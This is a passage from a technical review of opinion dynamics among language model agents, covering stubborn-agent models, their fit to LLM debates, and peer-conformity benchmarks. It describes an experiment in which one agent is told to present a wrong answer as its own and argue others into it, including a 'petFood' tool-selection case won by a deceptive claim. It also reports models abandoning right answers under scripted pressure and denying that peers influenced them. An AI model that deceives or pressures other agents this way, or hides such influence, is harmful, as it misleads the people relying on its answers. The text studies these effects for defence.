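Distance can limit a stubborn agent's reach, but only in infinite groups. *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* (Mobilia, 2003) models one biased agent on an infinite grid where agents copy only their nearest neighbours. Its neighbours can change its answer, so it is not fully stubborn, but it keeps reverting to the answer it favours. It eventually converts everyone on a line or a flat grid, though extremely slowly on the flat grid. In three dimensions, its influence weakens with distance. This is because tracing any agent's answer back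 from copy to copy gives a random path, which is certain to reach the biased agent on a line or a flat grid but may never reach it in three dimensions. In a finite connected network, the path always reaches the biased agent eventually, so distance only delays its influence.

### Influence from a hub, a complete network and a leaf

Once ordinary agents have some lasting attachment, the stubborn agent's position affects the outcome as well as the speed. Abedini and colleagues compare three positions: the hub of a star, a place in a complete network, and a leaf, which exchanges messages only with the hub. In their version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model, an agent gives weight $\theta$ to its first opinion and divides the rest between its current opinion, with fraction $\alpha$, and its peers. The effective peer pull, the share of its settled opinion that comes from peers, is then

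$$\psi = \frac{(1-\theta)(1-\alpha)}{1-(1-\theta)\,\alpha}$$

An agent with $\theta = 0.2$ and no inertia has an effective peer pull of 0.8. Raising inertia to $\alpha = 0.75$ lowers the pull to 0.5. Inertia here takes weight from the peers but not from the agent's first opinion, so the first opinion has more influence on the final answer.

Now let $N$ be the number of agents, one of them fully stubborn, and let every ordinary agent have the same $\psi$. The influence weight $w$ is what each ordinary agent gives the stubborn one in a complete network, or what the hub gives it if it is a leaf. The stubborn agent's share of the group's settled average is

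$$r_{\text{hub}} = \frac{1}{N}+\frac{N-1}{N}\,\psi$$

$$r_{\text{complete}} = \frac{1}{N}+\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{w\,\psi}{1-\psi(1-w)}$$

$$r_{\text{leaf}} = \frac{1}{N}+\frac{w\,\psi\,\big(1+(N-2)\psi\big)}{N\big(1-\psi^2(1-w)\big)}$$

The term $1/N$ is the stubborn agent's own opinion, which counts towards the average like any other. The rest is its influence on the others. Take six agents with $\psi = 0.5$ and equal weights of 0.2:

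- At the hub, the stubborn agent is the only one that the five leaves hear, so it supplies half of each leaf's settled opinion. Its share of the average is (1 + 5 × 0.5)/6 = 0.58.
- In a complete network, let $x$ be its share of each ordinary agent's opinion. It reaches an agent directly, with weight 0.2, and through the other four, with weight 0.8, so $x = 0.5(0.2+0.8x)$, which gives $x = 1/6$. Its share of the average is (1 + 5/6)/6 = 0.31.
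- At a leaf, it supplies 0.125 of the hub's opinion and half of that, 0.0625, of each of the other four leaves' opinions. Its share of the average is (1 + 0.125 + 4 × 0.0625)/6 = 0.23.

The three totals understate the effect of position because they include the stubborn agent's own opinion, which would give it a share of 1/6, or 0.17, even if it influenced no one. Without that opinion, the stubborn agent supplies on average 50% of the others' opinions from the hub, 17% in the complete network and 7.5% from a leaf.

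The same calculation for other values of $\psi$ shows how quickly a stubborn agent loses ground as the others become firmer.

| Effective peer pull ψ | Share from the hub | Share in a complete network | Share from a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no lasting attachment) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Abedini and colleagues prove that this order, hub above complete network above leaf, holds for any group of three or more whenever $\psi$ and $w$ lie strictly between 0 and 1. With six agents, they find that a stubborn agent supplies more than half of the average when $\psi$ is above 0.4 if it is a hub, or above 0.77 if it is in a complete network with equal weights. With $\psi = 0.5$, a stubborn leaf cannot reach one half even if the hub ignores every other leaf.

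Adding ordinary agents helps only if it reduces the weight that others give the stubborn agent. With equal weights, the stubborn agent's share of influence falls towards zero in a complete network or at a leaf, but at the hub it never falls below $\psi$. If a persuasive stubborn agent in a complete network keeps a weight of 0.2 however many others join, its share levels off at 17% when $\psi = 0.5$.

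### An experiment with one persistent wrong agent

Abedini and colleagues tested the predicted order with six model families. Their groups of six agents answered 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and 100 from ToolBench, in which agents choose the right software tool for a user's request. Each question had five options. The agents answered alone, then exchanged messages and revised their answers for ten rounds. Five agents received ordinary instructions to collaborate. The sixth received a random wrong answer and instructions to present it as its own view and rebut any agent that disagreed.

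The outcome measure is the share of ordinary agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. It covers only questions that all the ordinary agents had answered correctly by the end of a run without the wrong agent. Averaged over all models and settings, this share was 0.65 with the wrong agent at the hub, 0.33 in a complete network and 0.24 with the wrong agent at a leaf. Averaging the published results for each model separately gives the same order for all six models.

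| Model | Wrong agent at the hub | In a complete network | At a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The averages of 0.65, 0.33 and 0.24 are close to the shares of 0.58, 0.31 and 0.23 in the worked example only by coincidence. The experiment counts changed answers among the other agents, while the formula gives the stubborn agent's share of the opinion averaged over all agents, including itself, for an arbitrarily chosen $\psi$. Suppose the five ordinary agents start by giving the right answer a probability of 0.9 and have $\psi = 0.5$, and the stubborn agent is wrong. With the stubborn agent at the hub, its share is 0.58 and the others settle at 0.45, so all five flip if there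 is only one rival answer. In a complete network, its share is 0.31, the others settle at 0.75, and none flips.

The experiment therefore tests only the predicted order, and other theories would predict the same one. When the wrong agent is the hub of the star, the leaves never receive a message from a correct agent, whereas each ordinary agent in a complete network receives four correct answers and one wrong one. An agent that simply followed the majority would therefore also do much worse in the star. The difference between a complete network and a star with the wrong agent at a leaf is less clear than the hub effect. It is only a few points for some models and reverses in some individual settings.

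The results also do not separate the effect of stubbornness from the effects of persuasion and compliance. The wrong agent was instructed to win over at least 60% of its peers, show no doubt and argue harder when others resisted. In half of the settings, the ordinary agents were instructed to be extremely agreeable and to move most of the way towards any peer that gave reasons.

One ToolBench question shows how much persuasion can add to a wrong agent's influence. A user wanted to send a text message, and all five ordinary agents, running on Gemini 3 Flash, chose the tool named "SMS_v2". The wrong agent, at a leaf, argued for a tool named "petFood", claiming that the obvious name was a trap and that "petFood" was the messaging service's real internal name. After one round, the hub gave "petFood" a probability of 0.8, although its other four neighbours disagreed. The other leaves followed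 a round later, and no agent changed back. If the hub had weighted its five neighbours equally, it could have reached only about 0.3. It must have given the wrong agent nearly 80% of the weight, apparently because the argument sounded more sophisticated than the obvious answer.

### More agents and firmer agents

Increasing the group from four agents to eight generally led to fewer overturned answers. The reduction was largest in complete networks and when the wrong agent was a leaf, and smaller when it was the hub. The formulas predict this pattern. With $\psi = 0.5$ and equal weights, going from four agents to eight cuts the stubborn agent's share from 0.44 to 0.23 in a complete network, but only from 0.63 to 0.56 when that agent is the hub.

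Ordinary agents also did better when they were moderately rather than highly agreeable, with instructions to update only if a peer exposed a real flaw in their reasoning. In the published results, this change reduced the average rate of overturned answers from 0.80 to 0.51 with the wrong agent at the hub, from 0.38 to 0.27 in a complete network, and from 0.31 to 0.17 with the wrong agent at a leaf. Telling the ordinary agents to argue more persuasively lowered the rates further in most cases. Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model, hardly benefited from either change.

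Results from two models contradict the theory's prediction that a lower $\psi$ always protects agents. In the complete network, highly agreeable GPT-OSS-120B agents lost about 5% of their correct answers, while moderately agreeable ones lost about 14%. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were about 3% and 16%. This is probably because each ordinary agent had four peers that were right, and a highly agreeable agent can follow that majority instead of averaging in the dissenter's answer. At the hub, where no such majority is visible, high agreeableness made both models much more vulnerable.

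The measure counts only harmful changes of answer, so it misses the drawbacks of firmness. Abedini and colleagues warn that stubborn ordinary agents make agreement harder, and that a less competent stubborn agent can distort the outcome even when there is no attacker. They therefore also test a defence that gives unreliable agents less weight.

### Committed minorities

Even a single stubborn agent eventually wins when the others average opinions or copy each other at random, but agents that look for a pattern in what others do can resist a small minority indefinitely. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested such agents in a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two letters, and each gains 100 points if they match or loses 50 if they do not. Each agent sees its last few interactions,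 usually five, and does not know that it belongs to a larger group.

In one experiment, "committed" agents that always chose one letter joined a group that had agreed on the other. When there were enough committed agents, the whole group switched to their letter. With fewer, both letters remained in use.

A simple rule shows why a threshold can appear. Suppose an ordinary agent switches only if it saw the new letter in at least three of its last five interactions. If 10% of a large group is committed, an ordinary agent meets this condition less than 1% of the time at first, and the few that switch soon switch back. As the committed share rises, temporary converts start to convert others. Under this rule, all the ordinary agents switch once the committed share passes about 17%.

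Real models varied far more than this. In most groups, the agents had no clear preference between the letters on their first move, yet they usually converged on the same letter, which Ashery and colleagues call the strong convention. The number of committed agents needed to displace a letter depended heavily on which letter it was.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed against the strong letter | Against the weak letter |
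|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weak letter without any committed agents, while Llama 2 agents gave up the strong letter only when a two-thirds majority of the group was committed to the other. Ashery and colleagues compare these figures with thresholds of 10% to 40% in theoretical models and 25% in an experiment with people. No single threshold fits the four models, all now several generations old, and each figure comes from at most ten runs.

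Neither letter is correct, and agents earn points only for agreeing, so the experiment does not measure accuracy. But it suggests that a stubborn minority can persuade the other agents much more easily when it promotes an answer they already tend towards. If the same holds for questions of fact, a few stubborn agents could quickly spread a misconception that a model already leans towards but would struggle to spread an arbitrary error.

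### When the stubborn agent is right

The formulas for influence do not account for whether an agent is correct, so a fully stubborn agent pulls the group towards its answer equally strongly whether that answer is right or wrong. If the other agents have no lasting attachment to their own answers, the group eventually becomes as accurate as the stubborn agent is alone. For example, if there are four other agents that are each right 60% of the time, adopting the stubborn agent's answer is more accurate than a vote of all five when the stubborn agent is right more than about 73% of the time.

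When the ordinary agents in a large group copy others at random, the group's long-run accuracy depends only on its stubborn agents. Suppose there are 25 stubborn agents, each independently right 60% of the time. After long copying, a vote of the whole group is right only about 76% of the time, compared with 85% for a direct vote among the 25, because copying adds noise and the ordinary agents' own knowledge no longer affects the result.

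Abedini and colleagues always gave their stubborn agent a wrong answer, so their rates don't measure how many mistakes a stubborn agent with the right answer would correct. An agreeable group that looks fragile in such a test might gain as much accuracy from a correct stubborn agent as it loses to a wrong one.

In theory, a stubborn agent's position matters as much when it is right as when it is wrong. Suppose five ordinary agents give the right answer to a yes/no question a probability of 0.45, so they all start out wrong, and a sixth is certain of the right answer and never changes its answer. With $\psi = 0.5$ and equal weights, the five settle at 0.73 if the sixth agent is the hub of a star network and at 0.54 in a complete network, so the whole group ends up right in both cases. If the sixth agent is a leaf of the star, the hub settles at 0.52 and the other four leaves at 0.48, and the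 group still votes four to two for the wrong answer.

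## How well opinion models describe language model agents

The formulas for a stubborn agent's influence need values for stubbornness, inertia and the influence weights. Researchers can't read these directly from a language model, so they estimate them from recorded discussions. They turn each agent's contribution in each round into a number, then search for the values that best reproduce those numbers.

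### Estimating stubbornness from a transcript

Suppose an agent starts by giving a claim a probability of 0.2, reads peers who stay at 0.9, and moves to 0.48. It has covered 0.28 of a gap of 0.7, so it gives its peers a weight of 0.4. The remaining 0.6 is a mixture of stubbornness and inertia, which only a second round can separate. If that weight is all inertia, the agent will move to 0.648 in the second round, and if it is all stubbornness, the agent will stay at 0.48. If the agent reports 0.564, halfway between the two, then stubbornness ($\theta$) and inertia each have a weight of 0.3.

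Real agents' opinions are noisy and their peers' opinions change too, so researchers fit the weights to many rounds by minimising the squared differences between predicted and observed opinions. To measure opinions, some researchers ask the agents to report probabilities. Others let agents write freely and use a second model to score how far each message leans to one side.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*. Five copies of the same model discussed "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds, starting from assigned views that ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. Noah is fictional, so the models had no facts to draw on. Across the five models, estimated average stubbornness ranged from 0.02 for Mistral Large to 0.18 for GPT-4o mini. But when one agent from each model joined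 a mixed discussion, Mistral Large had the highest estimate, 0.14, and the others were at or near zero.

He and colleagues call the discussions largely consistent with the Friedkin-Johnsen model. The support is weak because they fitted five free parameters per agent to 19 updates and did not predict any unseen rounds. When they tested the Friedkin-Johnsen model, they also kept each agent's first message in its prompt, which may encourage the agent to stick to its first answer.

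A better check is to give agents a known stubbornness and see whether the method recovers it. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports such a test. Each agent's belief is a number stored outside the language model. One model call turns the number into a short comment, another scores which side the comment supports, and a formula updates the listeners' beliefs. The researchers set stubbornness to seven levels, then estimated it from how much listeners' beliefs changed after they heard speakers whose true beliefs were on record.

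The estimates ranked the seven levels of stubbornness correctly with all four language models but were generally too low. With GPT-5.4 mini, the estimate was 88% for an agent built to keep 91% of its first opinion in the long run, and 8% for an agent built to keep 23%. Agents tended to exaggerate their views in comments, so listeners moved further than the speakers' real beliefs justified and seemed less stubborn than they were.

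In groups with stubborn camps at both extremes, the agents' final beliefs also closely matched the Friedkin-Johnsen predictions, which shows that ordinary text can carry opinions precisely enough for the equations to work. But a formula revised the agents' opinions, so the match doesn't show that language models revise their own opinions this way.

### Close fits and poor fits to the same rule

Most of these studies report $R^2$, the share of the variation in the data that a rule's predictions account for. A perfect rule scores 1, a rule that always predicts the average scores 0, and one that predicts worse than the average does scores below 0.

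Abedini and colleagues fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen rule to the probabilities that agents reported over ten rounds in their experiment with one persistently wrong agent, fitting each question separately. The average $R^2$ ranged from 0.85 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash. In a stricter test, they fitted rounds 0 to 7 and predicted rounds 8 to 10 from the fitted equations alone, with $R^2$ values of 0.77 to 0.97. Refitting after each new round improved most of these predictions, so the agents' weights probably shift somewhat during a discussion.

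Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, obtained far worse results from the same family of rules. They arranged three copies of a model in a ring, so that each read only one neighbour. The agents received a list of symptoms, gave probabilities for the five most likely of 42 diseases, and revised their lists five times. The researchers ran each of ten cases three times, fitted a rule to two of the runs and used it to predict the third. The held-out $R^2$ was about 0.05 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.10 for Qwen3-32B and 0.13 for gpt-oss-20b. Adding stubbornness to DeGroot averaging did not improve the predictions.

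Much of this contradiction comes from what each $R^2$ measures. Abedini and colleagues scored predictions of the opinions themselves, while Pokharel and Dantu scored predictions of the change from one round to the next. Consider two agents whose opinions hover around opposite values:

| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Agent B | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

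A rule that always predicts "no change" has an $R^2$ of 0.98 on the opinions, because its predictions are high for A and low for B, but an $R^2$ of zero on the changes in opinion. Pokharel and Dantu chose to evaluate changes so that this trivial rule would not score well.

The held-out rounds in Abedini and colleagues' study may have been easy to predict for the same reason. They note that their discussions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no change after round 7 might also have done well. Their results table gives figures only for the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, with no such baseline for comparison. Still, the equations tracked discussions in which agents moved a long way, from a right answer to a wrong one, which a forecast of no change from the start could not have done.

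The wrong agent also makes the data easier to fit, because it pushes in the same direction every round and produces a long, smooth movement that averaging rules describe well. Pokharel and Dantu had no such agent, and in their runs the probability of the correct disease typically varied by only 0.09 with Qwen3-32B and 0.12 with gpt-oss-20b. With movements that small, random variation in the reported probabilities could account for much of each change.

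### The limit on what averaging can do

There is a more basic reason why averaging rules can fail. Suppose no agent starts with a probability above $M$ for the correct answer. If nobody is above $M$ in round $t$, then

$$x_i(t+1) = (1-\theta_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + \theta_i\,x_i(0) \;\le\; (1-\theta_i)\,M + \theta_i\,M = M$$

so nobody is above $M$ in the next round either, or in any later one. The same argument with the inequality reversed shows that no opinion falls below the lowest starting value. Mathematicians call the set of all weighted averages of some points their convex hull, so this is the convex-hull property.

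When agents only average their opinions, none can become more confident in the right answer than the most confident agent was at the start. If three agents initially assign it probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, averaging can't raise any of them above 0.7. If the question is yes/no and every agent starts below 0.5, they all stay wrong.

With three or more options, averaging can still produce a correct answer that no agent gave. Suppose two agents each assign a probability of 0.4 to the correct option and 0.6 to a wrong one, but they favor different wrong options. Their average is 0.4 for the correct option and 0.3 for each wrong one, so both agents make a corrective flip even though neither has become more confident in the correct answer.

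A rise above the highest starting value must therefore come from something other than averaging. One possible source is new reasoning, as when a peer's message leads an agent to recheck a calculation and find a mistake. Another is a belief fixed in training that the agent's first answer did not fully express.

Agents might also treat agreement as extra evidence. If two agents start out undecided about a claim and independent evidence raises each one's confidence to 0.8, correctly pooling the evidence gives 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94. If both learned the claim from the same training data, the second opinion adds nothing and confidence should stay at 0.8. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) proposes a rule in which agents choose among discrete answers and a conformity parameter sets how strongly their peers' choices influence them. Under such a rule, strong conformity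 can make an agent nearly certain of an answer that no agent was certain of at first.

### Adding a hidden anchor

Pokharel and Dantu often saw such rises. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of COVID, the correct diagnosis, climbed from 0.60 to 0.93. They therefore replaced the pull towards the first opinion with a pull towards a hidden anchor, a set of probabilities that the agent never states:

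$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \eta\,\big(x_j(t)-x_i(t)\big) + a_i\,\big(h_i-x_i(t)\big)$$

Here $j$ is the neighbour that agent $i$ reads, $\eta$ is the pull of that neighbour, $h_i$ is the anchor and $a_i$ is the anchor's strength. The rule becomes DeGroot averaging when $a_i = 0$, and the Friedkin-Johnsen rule when the anchor equals the agent's first opinion. If the anchor lies outside the range of the first opinions, the agents can leave that range. For example, if all agents start at 0.60 with an anchor of 0.98 and an anchor strength of 0.34, the average Pokharel and Dantu estimated for Llama, they would reach 0.93 in five rounds.

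The fit directly gives only the product of the anchor and its strength. Dividing that product by the estimated strength gives the anchor, so if the strength is small, a slight error in its estimate can change the calculated anchor a lot.

| Model | Held-out R², DeGroot | Held-out R², Friedkin-Johnsen | Held-out R², hidden anchor | Runs that rose more than 0.10 above the highest start | Correct final diagnoses |
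|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 77% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 23% | 57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 27% | 57% |

On the runs used for fitting, the hidden-anchor rule beat the others with every model, with an $R^2$ of 0.61 to 0.86. A better fit was almost guaranteed, because each anchor contains a probability for all 42 diseases. This gives the rule about 130 adjustable parameters, compared with four for the Friedkin-Johnsen rule and one for DeGroot. On held-out runs with gpt-oss-20b, the hidden-anchor rule's predictions were worse than guessing the average change, because the extra parameters had mostly fit noise.

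The result for Llama is harder to dismiss, but it comes from ten cases on one task and shows only that an anchor carries over to another run of the same case. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that the effect is nearly confined to one model and that calling the anchor an "internal belief" is an interpretation.

Small rises above the starting range are weak evidence for an anchor, because random variation could also produce them. With a threshold of 0.02 instead of 0.10, all three models exceeded their highest starting value in about 75% of runs. But if a run's three starting reports and 15 later ones were all random draws around the same value, the highest would be among the later ones 83% of the time. Only the larger rises need an explanation other than chance, and they were about three times as common with Llama as with the other two models.

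New reasoning probably contributed little to the large rises in the probability of the correct disease. Agents read their neighbour's explanation, but they were instructed not to reason aloud and to list their probabilities before giving a short explanation. Llama had the most runs with a large rise but the fewest correct diagnoses, partly because the measure counts a rise by any agent in any round, even if it is brief and the group later abandons the correct disease.

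### Consensus around a belief the agents already share

If copies of a model all have the same anchor, they can reach agreement without persuading each other. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) ran 80-round discussions among 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents on topics including bitcoin, veganism and remote work. Each agent started with an assigned view (for, neutral or against), and its prompt specified how much weight to give its own opinion and its neighbours'. The researchers could therefore use DeGroot's model to forecast the consensus without fitting any parameters.

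The agents converged. Over 315 discussions, the standard deviation of their final opinions averaged 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the forecast of whether they would end up for, neutral or against was right only 32% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Yazici and colleagues also ran groups that started with a large majority on one side. Groups that began mostly against bitcoin tended to stay that way, while groups that began mostly in favour could still turn against it. Groups discussing veganism drifted towards approval. The researchers conclude that the final opinion depends much more on the topic and the model's built-in bias than on the agents' starting opinions.

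DeGroot's model did predict how quickly the agents came to agree. In the model, disagreement is multiplied each round by $\lambda$, the second-largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the matrix of influence weights. Agreement is slower when $\lambda$ is larger, as it is in sparse networks and when agents give more weight to themselves. The observed time for disagreement to halve closely followed this prediction.

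A small shared bias could explain why the speed fits and the destination does not. Suppose every agent gives a weight $a$ to the same trained belief $h$ and averages as usual with the rest:

$$x(t+1) = (1-a)\,W\,x(t) + a\,h$$

Subtracting one agent's opinion from another's cancels $h$, so the disagreement still shrinks at nearly the usual rate. With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $a = 0.05$, it halves in 2.5 rounds, compared with 3.1 when $a = 0$. Meanwhile the whole group moves towards $h$. After 80 rounds, the starting opinions account for 0.95⁸⁰, or 1.7%, of the consensus. After three rounds they still account for 86%, so a bias might be hard to detect in a short debate even if it would determine the outcome of a long one.

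Probine and colleagues measured how much each of three components of an opinion model improves predictions: attachment to the first opinion, extra weight for like-minded peers, and a pull towards one position shared by all agents. They compared eight rules that included or left out these components on held-out discussions among 30 agents.

Only the shared position greatly reduced the error in the group's predicted average opinion, by 81% to 88% with Llama 3.1 and by 56% to 66% with Qwen 3. The exception was Gemma 3 on climate change, where the error rose slightly because the simpler rule was already accurate. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule did no better than DeGroot's, and giving like-minded peers extra weight changed the error by a few percent at most.

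A rule without peer influence often described the agents nearly as well as the full rule, and in several cases it was the best. In the full rule, Llama 3.1 agents gave their neighbours only 0.4% to 3.6% of their weight, compared with 5% to 17% for Qwen 3. An observer who saw only the Llama agents' final agreement might think they had convinced each other, when most had moved to the same opinion separately.

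Such a shared position most likely comes from training, but it could also come from errors in how models write and read messages. The belief-layer experiments used a transport question about an invented town, and a neutral formula updated every belief. When the agents had almost no stubbornness and an average starting belief of 0.50, groups settled at different points depending on which model wrote and read the comments: 0.50 with GPT-5.4, 0.44 with GPT-5.4 mini, 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. The last two models distorted messages mainly in one direction, and the small errors added up over the rounds.

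Groups with stubborn members stayed much closer to the predicted values because each agent's attachment to its first opinion kept correcting the drift. An experimenter could separate the two causes of drift, trained beliefs and errors in passing messages along, by asking agents to reconsider repeatedly without any messages. Only trained beliefs should still cause drift in that case.

On a factual question, a shared belief, or anchor, can correct agents that start with a wrong answer or just as easily mislead agents that start with a right one. If three copies of a model give the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and their anchor is 0.9, they all become more confident and stay right. If the anchor is 0.1 because the training data contained a popular misconception, they all move to the wrong answer and agree just as firmly. Their growing confidence and eventual unanimity are therefore evidence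 of what the model tends to believe, but not evidence that the belief is true.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Where first opinions came from | What the rule had to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abedini and colleagues | Agents' own answers, plus one fixed wrong agent | Opinions in later rounds of the same run | Friedkin-Johnsen R² of 0.77 to 0.97 |
| Pokharel and Dantu | Agents' own answers | Changes in another run of the same case | R² of 0.04 to 0.13 for averaging rules, −0.94 to 0.44 with an anchor |
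| Yazici and colleagues | Assigned | Final consensus, from instructed weights | 32% correct, against 33% by chance |
| Probine and colleagues | Assigned | Opinions in new runs | Shared position cuts error in the average by up to 88% |

The source of the first opinions matters as much as the choice of $R^2$. When an agent answers a question itself, its first answer usually reflects what it learned in training. The pull towards the first answer is then almost the same as the pull towards the trained belief, and the Friedkin-Johnsen rule can describe both. When an experimenter assigns an agent a view it would not have chosen, the two pulls differ, and in these experiments the pull towards the trained belief was much stronger. An estimate of $\theta$ from agents that chose their own answers may therefore poorly predict how firmly they would hold to an assigned answer.

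The studies also differed in how many fitted parameters their rules had. Yazici and colleagues fitted no weights. Probine and colleagues fitted one small set of parameters for each combination of model and topic. When they allowed a separate weight for every pair of connected agents, the fit to the training runs improved slightly, but predictions for new runs barely improved or got worse. Abedini and colleagues fitted a new set of weights for every question, which makes a close fit easier.

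Fitting each question separately may nevertheless be the right approach. Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen rule to groups of GPT-5.4 Mini agents answering difficult multiple-choice questions and found that the weights varied between questions. An agent's influence depended most on its confidence relative to its peers. A single $\theta$ for a model is therefore an average over questions on which the model behaves quite differently.

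Newer models do not all follow the same rule either. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) compared how well several rules fitted each model. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule fitted GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 best in all five runs. A rule in which opinions drift towards a common position fitted Gemini 3.7 Flash best in four of five runs, and a rule that pushes opinions towards the extremes fitted Claude Sonnet 5 best in all five.

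When the topic changed to a four-day working week, the rule that best described Claude Sonnet 5 changed to Friedkin-Johnsen, and the one that best described Gemini 3.7 Flash changed to the polarising rule. The ranking of six models by how much disagreement remained at the end was more stable, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two topics. A developer could therefore apply a ranking of models to a new topic more safely than a particular equation or value of $\theta$.

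## Keeping right answers and accepting corrections under peer pressure

The weights in an opinion model describe how far an agent moves, but not whether it moves towards the truth. Resistance and Receptivity take correctness into account. Resistance means keeping a right answer when peers contradict it, and Receptivity means giving up a wrong answer when peers offer the right one. Researchers measure both by scripting what the peers say, a method taken from social psychology.

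### Asch's experiments

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which a student sat among six to eight others and everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. The others worked for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People who do this task alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time. On those 12 rounds, the 123 students accepted the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never did, while a few did so nearly every time.

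A single opponent had little effect, with an error rate of 3.6%. Two opponents raised it to 13.6% and three to 31.8%, but larger groups, of up to 15, added little more. A partner who answered truthfully cut errors to a quarter of their usual level. A dissenter who was also wrong cut errors by about a third when the dissenter's line was closer to the right one than the majority's, and cut them to only 9% when it was further away.

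Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with students in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. In Asch's interviews, some students said they had decided that the group must be right, and others said they had gone along to avoid spoiling the results. It is unclear what it would mean for a language model to go along with an answer without believing it, so the tests below record only which answer a model gives.

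### The first language model versions

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from four families. Each model answered questions at the end of a written dialogue in which up to nine scripted participants had already answered. Of the factual questions, they used only those the model had answered correctly alone. All the models conformed to some extent. When the participants gave a random mixture of wrong answers, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B hardly changed, so its errors in the main test came from the participants' agreement, not the dialogue format.

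Models conformed more when they were less confident at the start and when the questions were harder. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama 3 8B tended to conform more in subjects where it was less accurate (a correlation of −0.78).

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, and tested 11 models on it. Six scripted peers answer before the model does. The peers are all wrong in one version and all right in another, so the published rates give both Resistance and Receptivity.

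| Model | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 4.7% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.9% | 70.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7% | 32.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 71.1% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.3% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 90.0% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.8% | 12.0% |

Qwen2-7B adopted almost any answer its peers gave. Llama 3.1 70B kept nine in ten of its right answers but accepted only one correction in eight. However, models that keep more of their right answers do not always accept fewer corrections. Llama 3.1 405B resisted wrong answers about as well as the 70B version and accepted more than twice as many corrections, while Llama 3.1 8B did worse than Qwen2-72B on both measures. Weng and colleagues note that following correct peers can be useful, but their tables mark a lower rate of following peers as better whether the peers are right or wrong, so a model that ignored all its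 peers would score best.

Two more versions give the peers a track record over five earlier questions. On average, for the largest model in each of five series, wrong peers with no track record overturned 23.5% of right answers. Peers that had answered the earlier questions correctly and then gave a wrong answer overturned 31.3%. When the peers had been wrong before and now gave the right answer, the models abandoned the right answer they had reached alone 47.2% of the time. Distrust of a group can therefore cause as many errors as trust, and a model that disagrees with its peers is not necessarily reasoning independently.

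Asking a model whether its peers influenced it is of little use. When models had changed their answers, Llama 3 70B's replies acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2-72B's in 7 of 260. Students who conformed in Asch's experiments also underestimated how often they had done so.

### Testing 23 models with four scripted peers

Hussain and Nielbo tested 23 openly available models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, each under 19 conditions, and graded more than a million responses. They used MMLU, a set of difficult science questions called GPQA, and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering answer options. Each model gave its solo answers without writing out any reasoning. The other conditions added a list of what other AI assistants had supposedly answered.

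Five of the conditions put increasing or differently worded pressure on answers that the model got right on its own. Another shows four correct peers to a model that was wrong on its own. The remaining 12 test six ways of reducing conformity, each once with four wrong peers and once with four correct ones.

| What the peers say | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
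| Three wrong peers and one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers, plain statements | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong peers, each "absolutely certain" | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
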